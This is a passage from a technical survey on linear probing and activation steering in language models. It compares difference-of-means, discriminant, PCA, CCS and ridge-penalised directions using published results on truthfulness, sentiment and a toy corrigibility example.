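Some differences remain after matching because the data format creates them. In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the two texts in each pair end in different letters. Let L be the change in activation when the answer is A instead of B, and suppose A is the corrigible answer in half of the questions. Apart from noise, the pairwise difference is then D + L in half of the pairs and D − L in the other half.

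The letter cancels in the average, so the difference of means is still D. It doesn't cancel in PCA, which uses squares. The uncentered matrix is DDᵀ + LLᵀ, and PCA returns the longer of the two vectors if they are perpendicular. Centered PCA always returns L. Balancing the answer letters therefore keeps the letter out of the difference of means but doesn't guarantee the same for the principal component.

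This could explain a result of Im and Li, who projected the corrigibility activations onto the directions that different methods found. The classes separated along the difference of means and along the classifier's weights, but not along either of the two PCA directions, which also steered less effectively. They conclude that the largest variation in these data doesn't lie along the behavior's direction, but they don't identify its source. The letter is a plausible source, since it separates the activations at every layer, but testing this would require comparing the principal component with L.

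PCA does better when the researcher makes the behavior dominate the differences between the texts. *Representation Engineering* applied PCA to unlabeled scenarios of high and low utility, each inside a prompt asking the model to consider the amount of utility. The first component explained far more of the variance than any other. Accuracy fell sharply without the prompt, so the success depended on how the texts were prepared as well as on PCA. Results also depend on the task. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, found that steering with PCA worked for translation between human languages but produced no valid translation from Python to JavaScript.

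### Clustering and contrast-consistent search

K-means with two clusters also looks for the strongest separation without using labels. It starts with two centers, assigns every activation to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The direction is the difference between the final centers, so it is a difference of means with the cluster assignments as labels. If the behavior separates the activations most strongly, those labels will resemble the researcher's. In the corrigibility example, they would mostly separate formal texts from informal ones.

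Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to use logic to find truth without labels. The researcher completes each question with "yes" and with "no", so that exactly one of the two texts is true, but doesn't tell the probe which. The researcher also normalizes the "yes" and "no" activations separately, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the wording of the answer. That paper adds a clustering step to remove other prominent features unrelated to knowledge.

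The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·x), where x is the normalized activation, θ is the weight vector and σ converts any number into a probability. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. The confidence loss penalizes the probe for giving both answers a probability near one half, which would keep the consistency loss low without distinguishing between them. Replacing θ with −θ turns every p into 1 − p and leaves both losses unchanged, so CCS, like PCA, needs labels to determine the sign of its direction.

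CCS also relies on something like the sign flip. "Yes" is true for some questions and false for others, so the truth difference points one way in some pairs and the opposite way in the rest. If "yes" is true for a share q of the questions, subtracting the averages leaves a fraction 4q(1 − q) of the variance that truth contributes to the differences. That is all of it when q is one half, 36 percent when q is 0.9, and none when "yes" is always true. This loss of variance is a likely reason why CCS and other methods for unlabeled pairs can fail when the true answers are unbalanced, as reported in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

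### Do the pairs or the objective carry CCS?

The post *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* argues that the prepared pairs account for almost all of CCS's accuracy. It cites results from Burns and colleagues on the same normalized pairs, where CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, PCA of the differences 69.2 percent, and a variant of discriminant analysis 69.8 percent. The post adds that the small gap may have nothing to do with logical consistency, because CCS learns its own threshold for calling a text true, while the other methods use zero.

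The post also gives a reason for the similarity, which it credits to Belrose. If X and Y are the scores of the two texts in a pair and each averages zero, then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two texts' scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA of differences maximizes this sum, so it already favors both properties that the CCS losses are designed to encourage. However, the comparison changes the objective while keeping the pairs constant, so it measures how little the objective mattered on those data, but not how much accuracy would fall without pairs.

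Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses of CCS separately on five datasets in Llama 2 7B. Average accuracy was 60 to 70 percent with the consistency loss alone and 81 to 100 percent with the confidence loss alone, which is close to the 87 to 100 percent of full CCS. On a dataset of film reviews, directions trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. On these datasets, the logical constraint that gives CCS its name therefore contributed less than the confidence loss, which favors directions of high variance.

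The argument about the pairs depends on which token the activations come from. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer, PCA of differences came within one percentage point of CCS on all five datasets. At the period after the answer, PCA fell to 56, 51 and 53 percent on three of them, while CCS stayed at 92, 98 and 93 percent. The texts and pairs were the same, so most of the gap on those three datasets came from the objective. They suggest that truth is especially likely to be a leading component at the answer token, but nothing in PCA favors truth when something else varies more.

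They propose replacing both losses with a relative measure. Adding the two activations in a pair cancels the feature that differs between them and keeps what they share, so along a good direction the sums should vary little compared with the individual activations. Two methods built on this idea have exact solutions and, unlike CCS, don't depend on a random starting point. With activations taken at the period, both methods reached at least 93 percent on the three datasets where PCA had failed.

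The relative measure also changes the kind of direction the pairs yield. In the corrigibility example with matched pairs, uncentered PCA of differences returns D, but the direction whose variance in the sums is smallest relative to its variance in the activations is about (1, −0.94). It lies 43 degrees from D and only 5 degrees from the Fisher discriminant. Matching cancels formality in the differences but doubles it in the sums, so a method that penalizes variance in the sums has to subtract formality, as the discriminant does.

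## How far does regularization move a probe's direction and its effect?

Increasing the regularization strength, which is the size of the penalty on a probe's weights, can turn the probe's direction from the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means. Detection and steering usually work best at different strengths, so a penalty that suits one can be a poor choice for the other. Researchers add the penalty to keep the weights small, mainly so that a probe fitted to few texts also works on new ones.

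### One family with two ends

To make the within-class covariance S invertible, Sadeghi and Becker add a constant k to its diagonal entries. The same constant connects the two estimators:

w(k) = (S + kI)⁻¹D.

Here D is the difference between the class means and I is the identity matrix. At k = 0, the formula gives the Fisher discriminant. When k is much larger than every variance in S, S + kI is almost kI. Multiplying D by its inverse then does little more than rescale D, so w(k) points almost exactly along D.

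In the corrigibility example, S is [[5, 4], [4, 5]] and D is (2, 0), so w(k) points along (5 + k, −4). With k = 5 this is (10, −4), about 22 degrees from D.

| k | Direction | Angle from D | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (5, −4) | 39° | 0.85 |
| 1 | (6, −4) | 34° | 0.85 |
| 5 | (10, −4) | 22° | 0.81 |
| 20 | (25, −4) | 9° | 0.76 |
| very large (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.74 |

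In the example, the principal components of S are the formality direction (1, 1), with variance 9, and the direction (1, −1), with variance 1. D has equal parts along both. The formula divides each part by the variance of its component plus k. At k = 0, the discriminant therefore gives the low-variance component nine times the weight of the high-variance one. At k = 5, the divisors are 14 and 6, and the ratio falls to 2.3. When k is very large, the divisors are nearly equal, so the two parts are nearly equal again, as in D.

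Sadeghi and Becker measure k in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the example, τ is 5, so k = τ gives the direction 22 degrees from D. At that setting, S gets the same weight as a covariance with the same total variance spread evenly over all dimensions.

### Ridge regression passes through the same directions

Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Applied to labels y of 0 and 1, it minimizes

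Σ(w·h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over n texts and λ is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (C + (λ/n)I)w = Cov(h, y), where C is the overall covariance. With these labels, Cov(h, y) equals p(1 − p)D, where p is the share of texts with the behavior. Since C is S + p(1 − p)DDᵀ, we can try the solution u = (S + kI)⁻¹D with k = λ/n:

(C + kI)u = D + p(1 − p)(D·u)D = [1 + p(1 − p)(D·u)]D.

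The result points along D, so u is the ridge solution up to a positive factor. Ridge regression on binary labels therefore gives exactly this family of directions. Raising λ moves the direction from the discriminant toward the difference of means, even though a researcher may still describe the method as linear regression.

A strong penalty also makes the weights in logistic regression point along D. It holds them near zero, where the model gives every text almost the same probability, p, and the slope of the loss is therefore proportional to D. With a very weak penalty and separable training texts, the weights approach the maximum-margin direction instead of the discriminant. No simple formula gives the directions in between, so findings about w(k) apply to logistic probes only by analogy.

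The regularization penalty changes the probe's direction only because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In whitened data, the discriminant and the difference of means have the same direction, and the probe has that direction at every penalty strength.

### Setting an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer just under halfway up each model. They used 13 values of k between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, plus D.

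The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with 5,882 reference answers marked true or false. The sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. Half of the questions and half of the reviews were used to compute the directions, and the rest to test them.

A fair steering test also needs a rule for how hard to push, because pushes of the same length along two directions can disturb a model to very different degrees, and one direction might look better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured the side effect of each push on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the push. They then tested each direction at the strength that gave the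 same side effect as a fixed small push along D.

They measured steering toward truth as the change in the margin by which the log-probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the strongest false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

### Detection and steering peak at different penalties

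In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best at k between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at D. Steering was strongest at k between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the difference of means.

The gap was widest for truthfulness. A push along the direction at k = τ, which was near the best detector, changed the answer margin 21 percent as much as a push along D in Llama, 25 percent as much in Qwen and 64 percent as much in Gemma. No other direction was clearly better than D. Gemma's difference of means was a poor detector of truth, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it still steered the model.

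For sentiment, by contrast, the best detectors steered about as strongly as D, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. Sadeghi and Becker also chose the k that steered most strongly on one part of the test data, and its effect on the rest was 27 to 56 percent stronger than D's.

A simple calculation accounts for much of this. Suppose the model's behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along D. A direction's effect relative to D is then its cosine with D, multiplied by how much harder the budget lets researchers push along it than along D. Near the best detectors, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of 63 to 76 degrees), and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to offset the low cosine. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations. It also explains how an intermediate direction can have a larger effect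 than D. Its cosine with D is still high, and if it disturbs neutral text less than D does, the budget allows a stronger push.

Sentiment rose more in Llama and Qwen than this calculation predicted, so parts of the push at right angles to D must have affected the output too.

### What changes with the texts and the layer

The probing and steering tests used different texts, which complicates the comparison. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words of it and the closing phrase. The truthfulness steering prompt included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of D. "Chosen k" is the k selected on one part of the test data, with its effect measured on the rest.

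| Concept | Model | k = τ, original texts | k = τ, matched texts | Chosen k, original texts | Chosen k, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
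| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The sentiment gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Matching also made the sentiment direction at k = τ much weaker, so most of the apparent difference between the two concepts came from the texts.

Gemma moved the other way on truthfulness. Without the instruction, the direction at k = τ now steered better than D, mainly because D lost about two-thirds of its effect. The 21 to 64 percent range therefore describes one set of prompts, not a fixed property of the three models.

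The order of the two peaks was more stable than the size of the effects. With matched texts, steering still peaked closer to D than detection did in all six combinations. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model, using fewer values of k, and the order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was a low layer of Llama, where D did not steer truthfulness. The order was less clear in four of the 59, because the ranges of nearly optimal k overlapped. The order also held when they rotated the activation toward a direction instead of adding the direction, in the four combinations where rotation could reach the budget.

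A third concept showed a weaker separation between D and the best detector. Using 4,000 questions about people, films and places, the researchers computed D as the direction from questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts to questions it never answered correctly. They steered the models toward "unknown" and measured what share of inconsistent wrong answers became "I don't know". Steering along D raised that share above the unsteered rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the best detector, at the same level of side effect, raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, a clear loss only in Llama.

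A direction's position in the family also affects how well it transfers to another model. Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between models with linear maps fitted to neutral text. A mapped probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A mapped difference of means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, and it kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which compresses differences near that limit. On a scale without the limit, the count was 9 of 12.

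This evidence comes from only three models and three concepts, and the directions come from a formula instead of the trained logistic probes that most researchers use. The steering measures also track shifts in probability, and the margin can shift without changing the model's answer. Still, because the order is consistent, it is risky to choose a penalty for detection and then reuse the probe for steering.

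### Why quiet components dominate an unpenalized regression

The weak steering near the discriminant could come from usefully subtracting nuisance features or from weights the probe assigned by accident. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyzes the accidental weights. Its regressions predict continuous targets, such as a person's year of birth, but its formula also applies to binary labels.

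Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components of all the activations. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. If z is an activation's coordinate on one component, f is the target with its average subtracted, and w is the weight, the problem is to minimize

Σ(wz − f)² + λw².

The derivative is zero when w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf. Dividing by the number of texts, n, gives

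w = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component. The penalty adds λ/n to each divisor, as k did before.

A component unrelated to the target has zero true covariance with it, but the covariance in a sample of n examples is rarely zero. If the component has standard deviation σ and the target has standard deviation 1, this accidental covariance is typically about σ/√n. Unpenalized regression divides it by σ², which gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), so components with smaller σ typically get larger accidental weights.

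Suppose there are 8,000 texts, and a relevant component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.2 with the target. Its covariance with the target is 0.4 and its variance is 4, so its weight is 0.4/4 = 0.1. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of 1.1 by chance, eleven times as large. With λ = 10,000, the penalty adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to each variance before the division. The relevant weight falls to 0.076, and the irrelevant one falls to about 0.0001.

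As λ grows, all the divisors become nearly equal, so the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. A component with high variance but no relation to the target therefore still gets almost no weight. For binary labels, the vector of covariances points along D.

### A synthetic task and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two settings. One is a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict sequences from a simple random process. The process moves among three hidden states and produces a symbol at each step, so the best predictor has to track the probability of each state. These probabilities are the target, and the correct prediction can be calculated exactly for any target value.

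The other setting is Llama-2-7B with 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model predicts the next digit, which gives the decade. To test a direction, the researchers replaced one name's component along it with another name's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's.

The intervention loss is the mean squared error between the model's output after an intervention and the correct output for the new target value. The decoding loss is the mean squared error in reading the target from the activation. Emneby and colleagues trained ridge probes with different values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They used DAS, which trains a direction on the results of interventions, as a reference.

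| Task | Method | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Unpenalized regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Synthetic | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Synthetic | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Birth year | Unpenalized regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

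On the synthetic task the angles compare planes, because the three probabilities sum to one and so have two independent dimensions.

Unpenalized regression had the lowest decoding loss in both settings, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. For birth years, its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe nearly halved that loss, and its direction was close to the DAS direction, even though interventions were used only to choose λ.

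In both settings, increasing the penalty λ first lowered the intervention loss and then raised it. For birth years, the λ with the lowest intervention loss also gave the smallest angle to the DAS direction.

Testing on held-out texts would have shown that the unpenalized birth-year probe overfit. Its decoding loss rose from 0.05 on its training texts to 0.38 on held-out texts, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. The same test would not have revealed the problem on the synthetic task, where the unpenalized probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe but still had no effect on the output.

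The weights were mostly where the formula predicts. On the synthetic task, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 percent of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be little more than rounding error, so the birth-year result is better evidence about information in real models. There, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The researchers also ran DAS on only the 100 components that the unpenalized probe weighted most, and it found no direction with a real effect on the predicted decade.

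The size of the interventions explains part of the contrast. Replacing one name's component with another's moves the activation by the natural difference between the two names, and names differ very little along the unpenalized direction. The variance along the ridge direction was about 180 times as large, so a typical replacement moved the activation about 13 times as far. Emneby and colleagues chose this rule to avoid activations that never occur naturally. It tests whether the model responds to the natural variation along a direction, but a larger push along the unpenalized direction might still have an effect. Sadeghi and Becker allowed larger pushes, up to their budget, and found that directions with k below about 0.1τ hardly steered truthfulness even then.

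The ridge direction is also close to the DAS direction partly because the researchers chose λ by the same intervention loss that DAS minimizes, on the same data. They reply that they could only choose from about a dozen directions already fitted to decoding, so one of these must already have been close to DAS. That is a fair point about the angle, but a researcher who can't run interventions can't find the right λ from decoding loss, which only rises with λ on the training data.

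Emneby and colleagues' proof shows why an unpenalized regression tends to put weight on low-variance, irrelevant components, but not that a penalized one finds the direction the model uses. The evidence that it does comes from one attribute in one language model and one small synthetic task. They have no equivalent theory for logistic probes.

### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

Researchers more often choose a penalty by how well the probe classifies held-out texts. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for logistic probes intended for steering. They try a range of penalties, keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and refit the probe with the validation texts included. They repeat the search for every model, layer and concept.

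Across six models and six datasets, tuning the probe's penalty raised average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the same probe with a preset penalty, and by 7.2 points over the difference of means. Part of the 7.2-point gap may come from the threshold for assigning labels, which was fit to the labels for the probe but set halfway between the class averages for the difference of means. Measuring AUROC would have removed that effect because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

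Gao and colleagues also measured each direction's stability by recomputing it 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the texts, and averaging the absolute cosines between the results. The median was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one. The difference of means was more stable on average than either, so stability and accuracy did not favor the same estimator.

Their theory helps interpret such figures. It splits a probe's weights into a part of length α along the true direction and an error of length σ perpendicular to it. The probe's cosine with the true direction is then α/√(α² + σ²). If two probes have independent errors, their cosine with each other is about α²/(α² + σ²), the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. A stability of 0.90 would then correspond to a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction. The actual cosine is probably lower, because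 probes that share most of their texts also share some of their errors.

The theory assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. The discriminant and the difference of means are then the same direction, so the penalty changes only the amount of noise. In real activations, the penalty also changes the direction being estimated, as in the corrigibility example, where S is exact and there is no noise to remove. A more stable probe may therefore be estimating a different direction more precisely.

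The main steering test in *RAPTOR* can't show whether choosing the penalty by accuracy gives a good penalty for steering. Each push is made just strong enough to bring the probe's own output to a target value, and it counts as a success if the output reaches that value. The success rate was 100 percent in every case, which follows almost directly from how the strength was chosen. In a further test, a language model judged 300 steered replies to prompts about films, and the tuned probe changed sentiment more than a competing method did. Neither test compares penalties. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering would often work better with a stronger penalty than the one that works best for detection.

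### When the detection score barely changes

A second weakness of choosing the penalty by accuracy is that accuracy sometimes hardly depends on it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which studies probes for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), reports that changing the penalty setting from 0.001 to 10 changed the detection score by at most 0.8 percent. It concludes that the direction is robust and needs no fine tuning. In an image model trained to recognize individual animals, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) found that the penalty changed AUROC by only 0.008 on average across the later layers, though it did change which training images made up the probe.

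A probe's direction can change substantially while its AUROC stays nearly the same. If we add a third number to the corrigibility example, with the same average in both classes and an independent variance of 0.01, the discriminant is (5, −4, 0), or (1, −0.8, 0) when scaled so that the first weight is 1. Changing the last weight from 0 to 1 turns the direction by 38 degrees but raises the variance of the scores only from 1.80 to 1.81, and the AUROC stays at 0.85. The AUROC therefore can't rule out a large weight on a component that varies so little, because the component hardly changes the scores.

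The same problem is milder for components that do matter. The discriminant has the highest AUROC in the family, so a small turn away from it lowers the AUROC very little. Between k = 0 and k = 1, the direction turns by 5 degrees and the AUROC falls by 0.006. When several penalties give AUROCs this close together, choosing among them with a small validation set may be almost random.

### What fixes the penalty

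The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so the reported value alone does not identify a direction. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, because Gemma's activations are much larger. A penalty of k = 1 is therefore about 100τ in Llama, which puts the direction close to the difference of means. In Gemma it is about 0.0002τ, which has almost no influence on the direction.

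Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by standardizing the activations, dividing each one by its standard deviation before fitting. This also changes the family. With a very strong penalty, the direction in the original coordinates is D with each entry divided by the variance of that activation, so the direction is generally not the difference of means.

In ridge regression k equals λ/n, where n is the number of texts, so a fixed λ has less influence as researchers add texts, and the probe approaches the discriminant. In that case the penalty only corrects for a small sample. If researchers instead raise λ in proportion to n, k stays the same, and the probe approaches a different direction from the discriminant. Two probes with different values of k would then still point in different directions with unlimited data, just as the discriminant and the difference of means do.

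The phrase "a linear probe" therefore does not specify a single direction until the researcher states the penalty, the scale of the activations and how the penalty changes with the number of texts.

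## Do truth directions from different methods change a model's answers equally?

In two experiments from 2023, shifting a model's activations along a difference of means changed its answers about truth more than shifting them along a trained probe's direction, in one case about five times as much. In a later comparison across 16 models, the difference of means had the weakest effect. The experiments shifted activations by different amounts and measured different kinds of answers, so the choice of method is only one possible cause of the conflicting results.

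### Truthful answers from LLaMA-7B

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered Meta's LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. They intervened on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many heads, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream.

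"Inference-Time Intervention" trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the end of a question and its answer, then selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out data. It added ασθ to each selected head's output while the model generated text, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength.

The table compares four choices of θ. The main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on ordinary web text with and without the push.

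| Direction | α | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The difference of means raised the main score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

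The push strength α was tuned separately for each direction, which gives every method a fair chance but doesn't equalize the side effects. The difference of means changed the model's predictions on web text more than four times as much as the probe did. For small pushes, this divergence grows with roughly the square of the push's length, while the benefit may grow in proportion to the length. On those assumptions, shortening the difference-of-means push to 47 percent of its length would lower its divergence to 0.06 and its gain to about 5.6 points, not far above the probe's 4.3. The estimate is rough because these pushes were not small, but much of the difference of means' lead over the probe could come from pushing harder.

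Measuring strength in standard deviations also makes the push along the difference of means (D) larger. In the corrigibility example, the activations have a standard deviation of 2.45 along D and 1.31 along the discriminant, so the same α pushes them almost twice as far along D.

However, the search could have selected a larger α for the probe but did not. Li and colleagues report that the difference of means tolerated stronger pushes better, which is a practical advantage even if each unit of push has no greater effect. The size of its 7.5-point lead is less certain, because the main score had a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs, or about 5 percentage points if that figure is a fraction.

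### Judging true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark had the model classify statements as true or false instead of answering freely. They built sets of short statements that the model could very probably classify correctly, using a fixed template for each set. One set places cities in countries ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), another compares two numbers, and another translates Spanish words. Some sets negate another set's statements with "not". The fixed templates limit variation other than truth within a set, and the different topics test whether a direction works for more than one subject.

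To choose which activations to change, they gave the model LLaMA-2-13B two labeled statements followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer from FALSE to TRUE. They found one group of influential activations at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it, and computed their directions from activations at that punctuation.

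Marks and Tegmark tested steering on Spanish translations, which they had not used to find any of the directions. The prompt contained a wrong translation labeled FALSE and a right one labeled TRUE, followed by a new statement for the model to judge. They added the direction to the activations that influence the model's answer when the statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true.

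They scored the result with a normalized indirect effect. Let d be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. If d is d₁ for true statements, d₀ for false statements, and d₀* for false statements after the push, the effect is

(d₀* − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀).

An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The formula for making the model call true statements false swaps the two classes.

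In each cell below, the first number is the effect of turning false statements true and the second is the effect of turning true statements false.

| Texts behind the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
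| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap on the 13B model. On that model, CCS trained on the cities and their negations reached 0.31, slightly below logistic regression, and 0.73, between the other two methods.

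The gap between logistic regression and the difference of means almost disappears on the 70B model. Over the four sets of true and false statements, the average effect on the 13B model was 0.24 for logistic regression and 0.72 for the difference of means. On the 70B model, the averages were 0.79 and 0.83. Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of means did best in seven of eight conditions, but that count weights its small leads on the 70B model and its large leads on the 13B model equally.

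On the 70B model, a ceiling effect may hide some of the difference between the methods. Both almost completely changed the model's answers from true to false, with averages of 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the difference of means. Changing answers from false to true was harder, and the averages were 0.58 and 0.68, respectively.

### How the scaling rule shortens a probe's push

Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same score on that probe as the average activation for true statements.

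Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let c be the length of the push. With μ₁ as the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ as that of the false ones, the rule is u·(μ₀ + cu) = u·μ₁. Since u·u is 1, this gives

c = u·(μ₁ − μ₀) = u·D = ‖D‖cos t,

where t is the angle between u and D. The difference of means has an angle of zero, so its push has the full length of D. A probe at angle t pushes only cos t times as far. In the corrigibility example, the discriminant is 39 degrees from D and its push would be 0.78 times as long.

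The rule makes sense because, if the model's judgment depends on the same score that the probe computes, this push should be enough to make the model judge an average false statement as it would an average true one. A weak effect is then evidence that the judgment depends on something else, though a longer push in the same direction might still work.

How much of the gap the scaling rule explains depends on the angle between the two directions, which the paper doesn't report, but the measured effects narrow the possibilities. With the city statements on the 13B model, logistic regression had 17 percent of the effect of the difference of means when changing answers one way and 21 percent the other way. If effects are proportional to length and both directions are equally effective per unit of length, the scaling rule would explain the whole gap at an angle of about 80 degrees for the first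 figure and 78 degrees for the second.

Alternatively, the model may respond only to the part of a push that lies along D. A push of length ‖D‖cos t at angle t to D has a component of only ‖D‖cos² t along D, so angles of about 66 and 63 degrees are enough to produce the observed ratios. Making the logistic regression push as long as D would then raise its effects from 0.13 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.41. That would close about 30 percent of the gap, and the difference in direction would account for the rest. This explanation is plausible because Sadeghi and Becker measured angles of 63 to 76 degrees between D and directions near their best detectors, though in other models.

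Both calculations assume that the response is proportional to the push. The difference between two probabilities has an upper limit and usually follows an S-shaped curve as the push grows, so a short push may have almost no effect while one twice as long reverses the answer. The rule could then explain well over 30 percent even if the second account is right.

The same rule may explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. Adding the "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but on the 13B model it reduced the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets. Because the sets are the same size, the combined difference of means is the average of the separate ones. If these are g + f and g − f, the f terms cancel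 and the average is g.

The feature f cancels because it changes sign between the sets. This should help a probe on other topics, but it also shortens the push from the length of g + f to that of g. In the 70B model, the two sets separate along a common direction, so little should cancel. Adding the second set hardly changed the effects in that model.

### The direction from likely text

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Because the passages are not factual statements, the difference of means between the two groups should represent how predictable a text is, not whether it is true.

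A probe trained on these passages does worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some datasets. In negated statements, the more probable ending tends to be the false one. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Yet adding the difference-of-means direction from the same passages to the 13B model's activations shifted its answers on false statements toward "true" with an effect of 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction from city statements. On the 70B model, the effect was 0.68, larger than the 0.58 for the city direction.

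Marks and Tegmark don't explain the result, but they note that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. This correlation explains why a predictability score can classify those statements. It doesn't by itself explain why changing the score in the activations changes the model's judgment, since the statement's wording stays the same.

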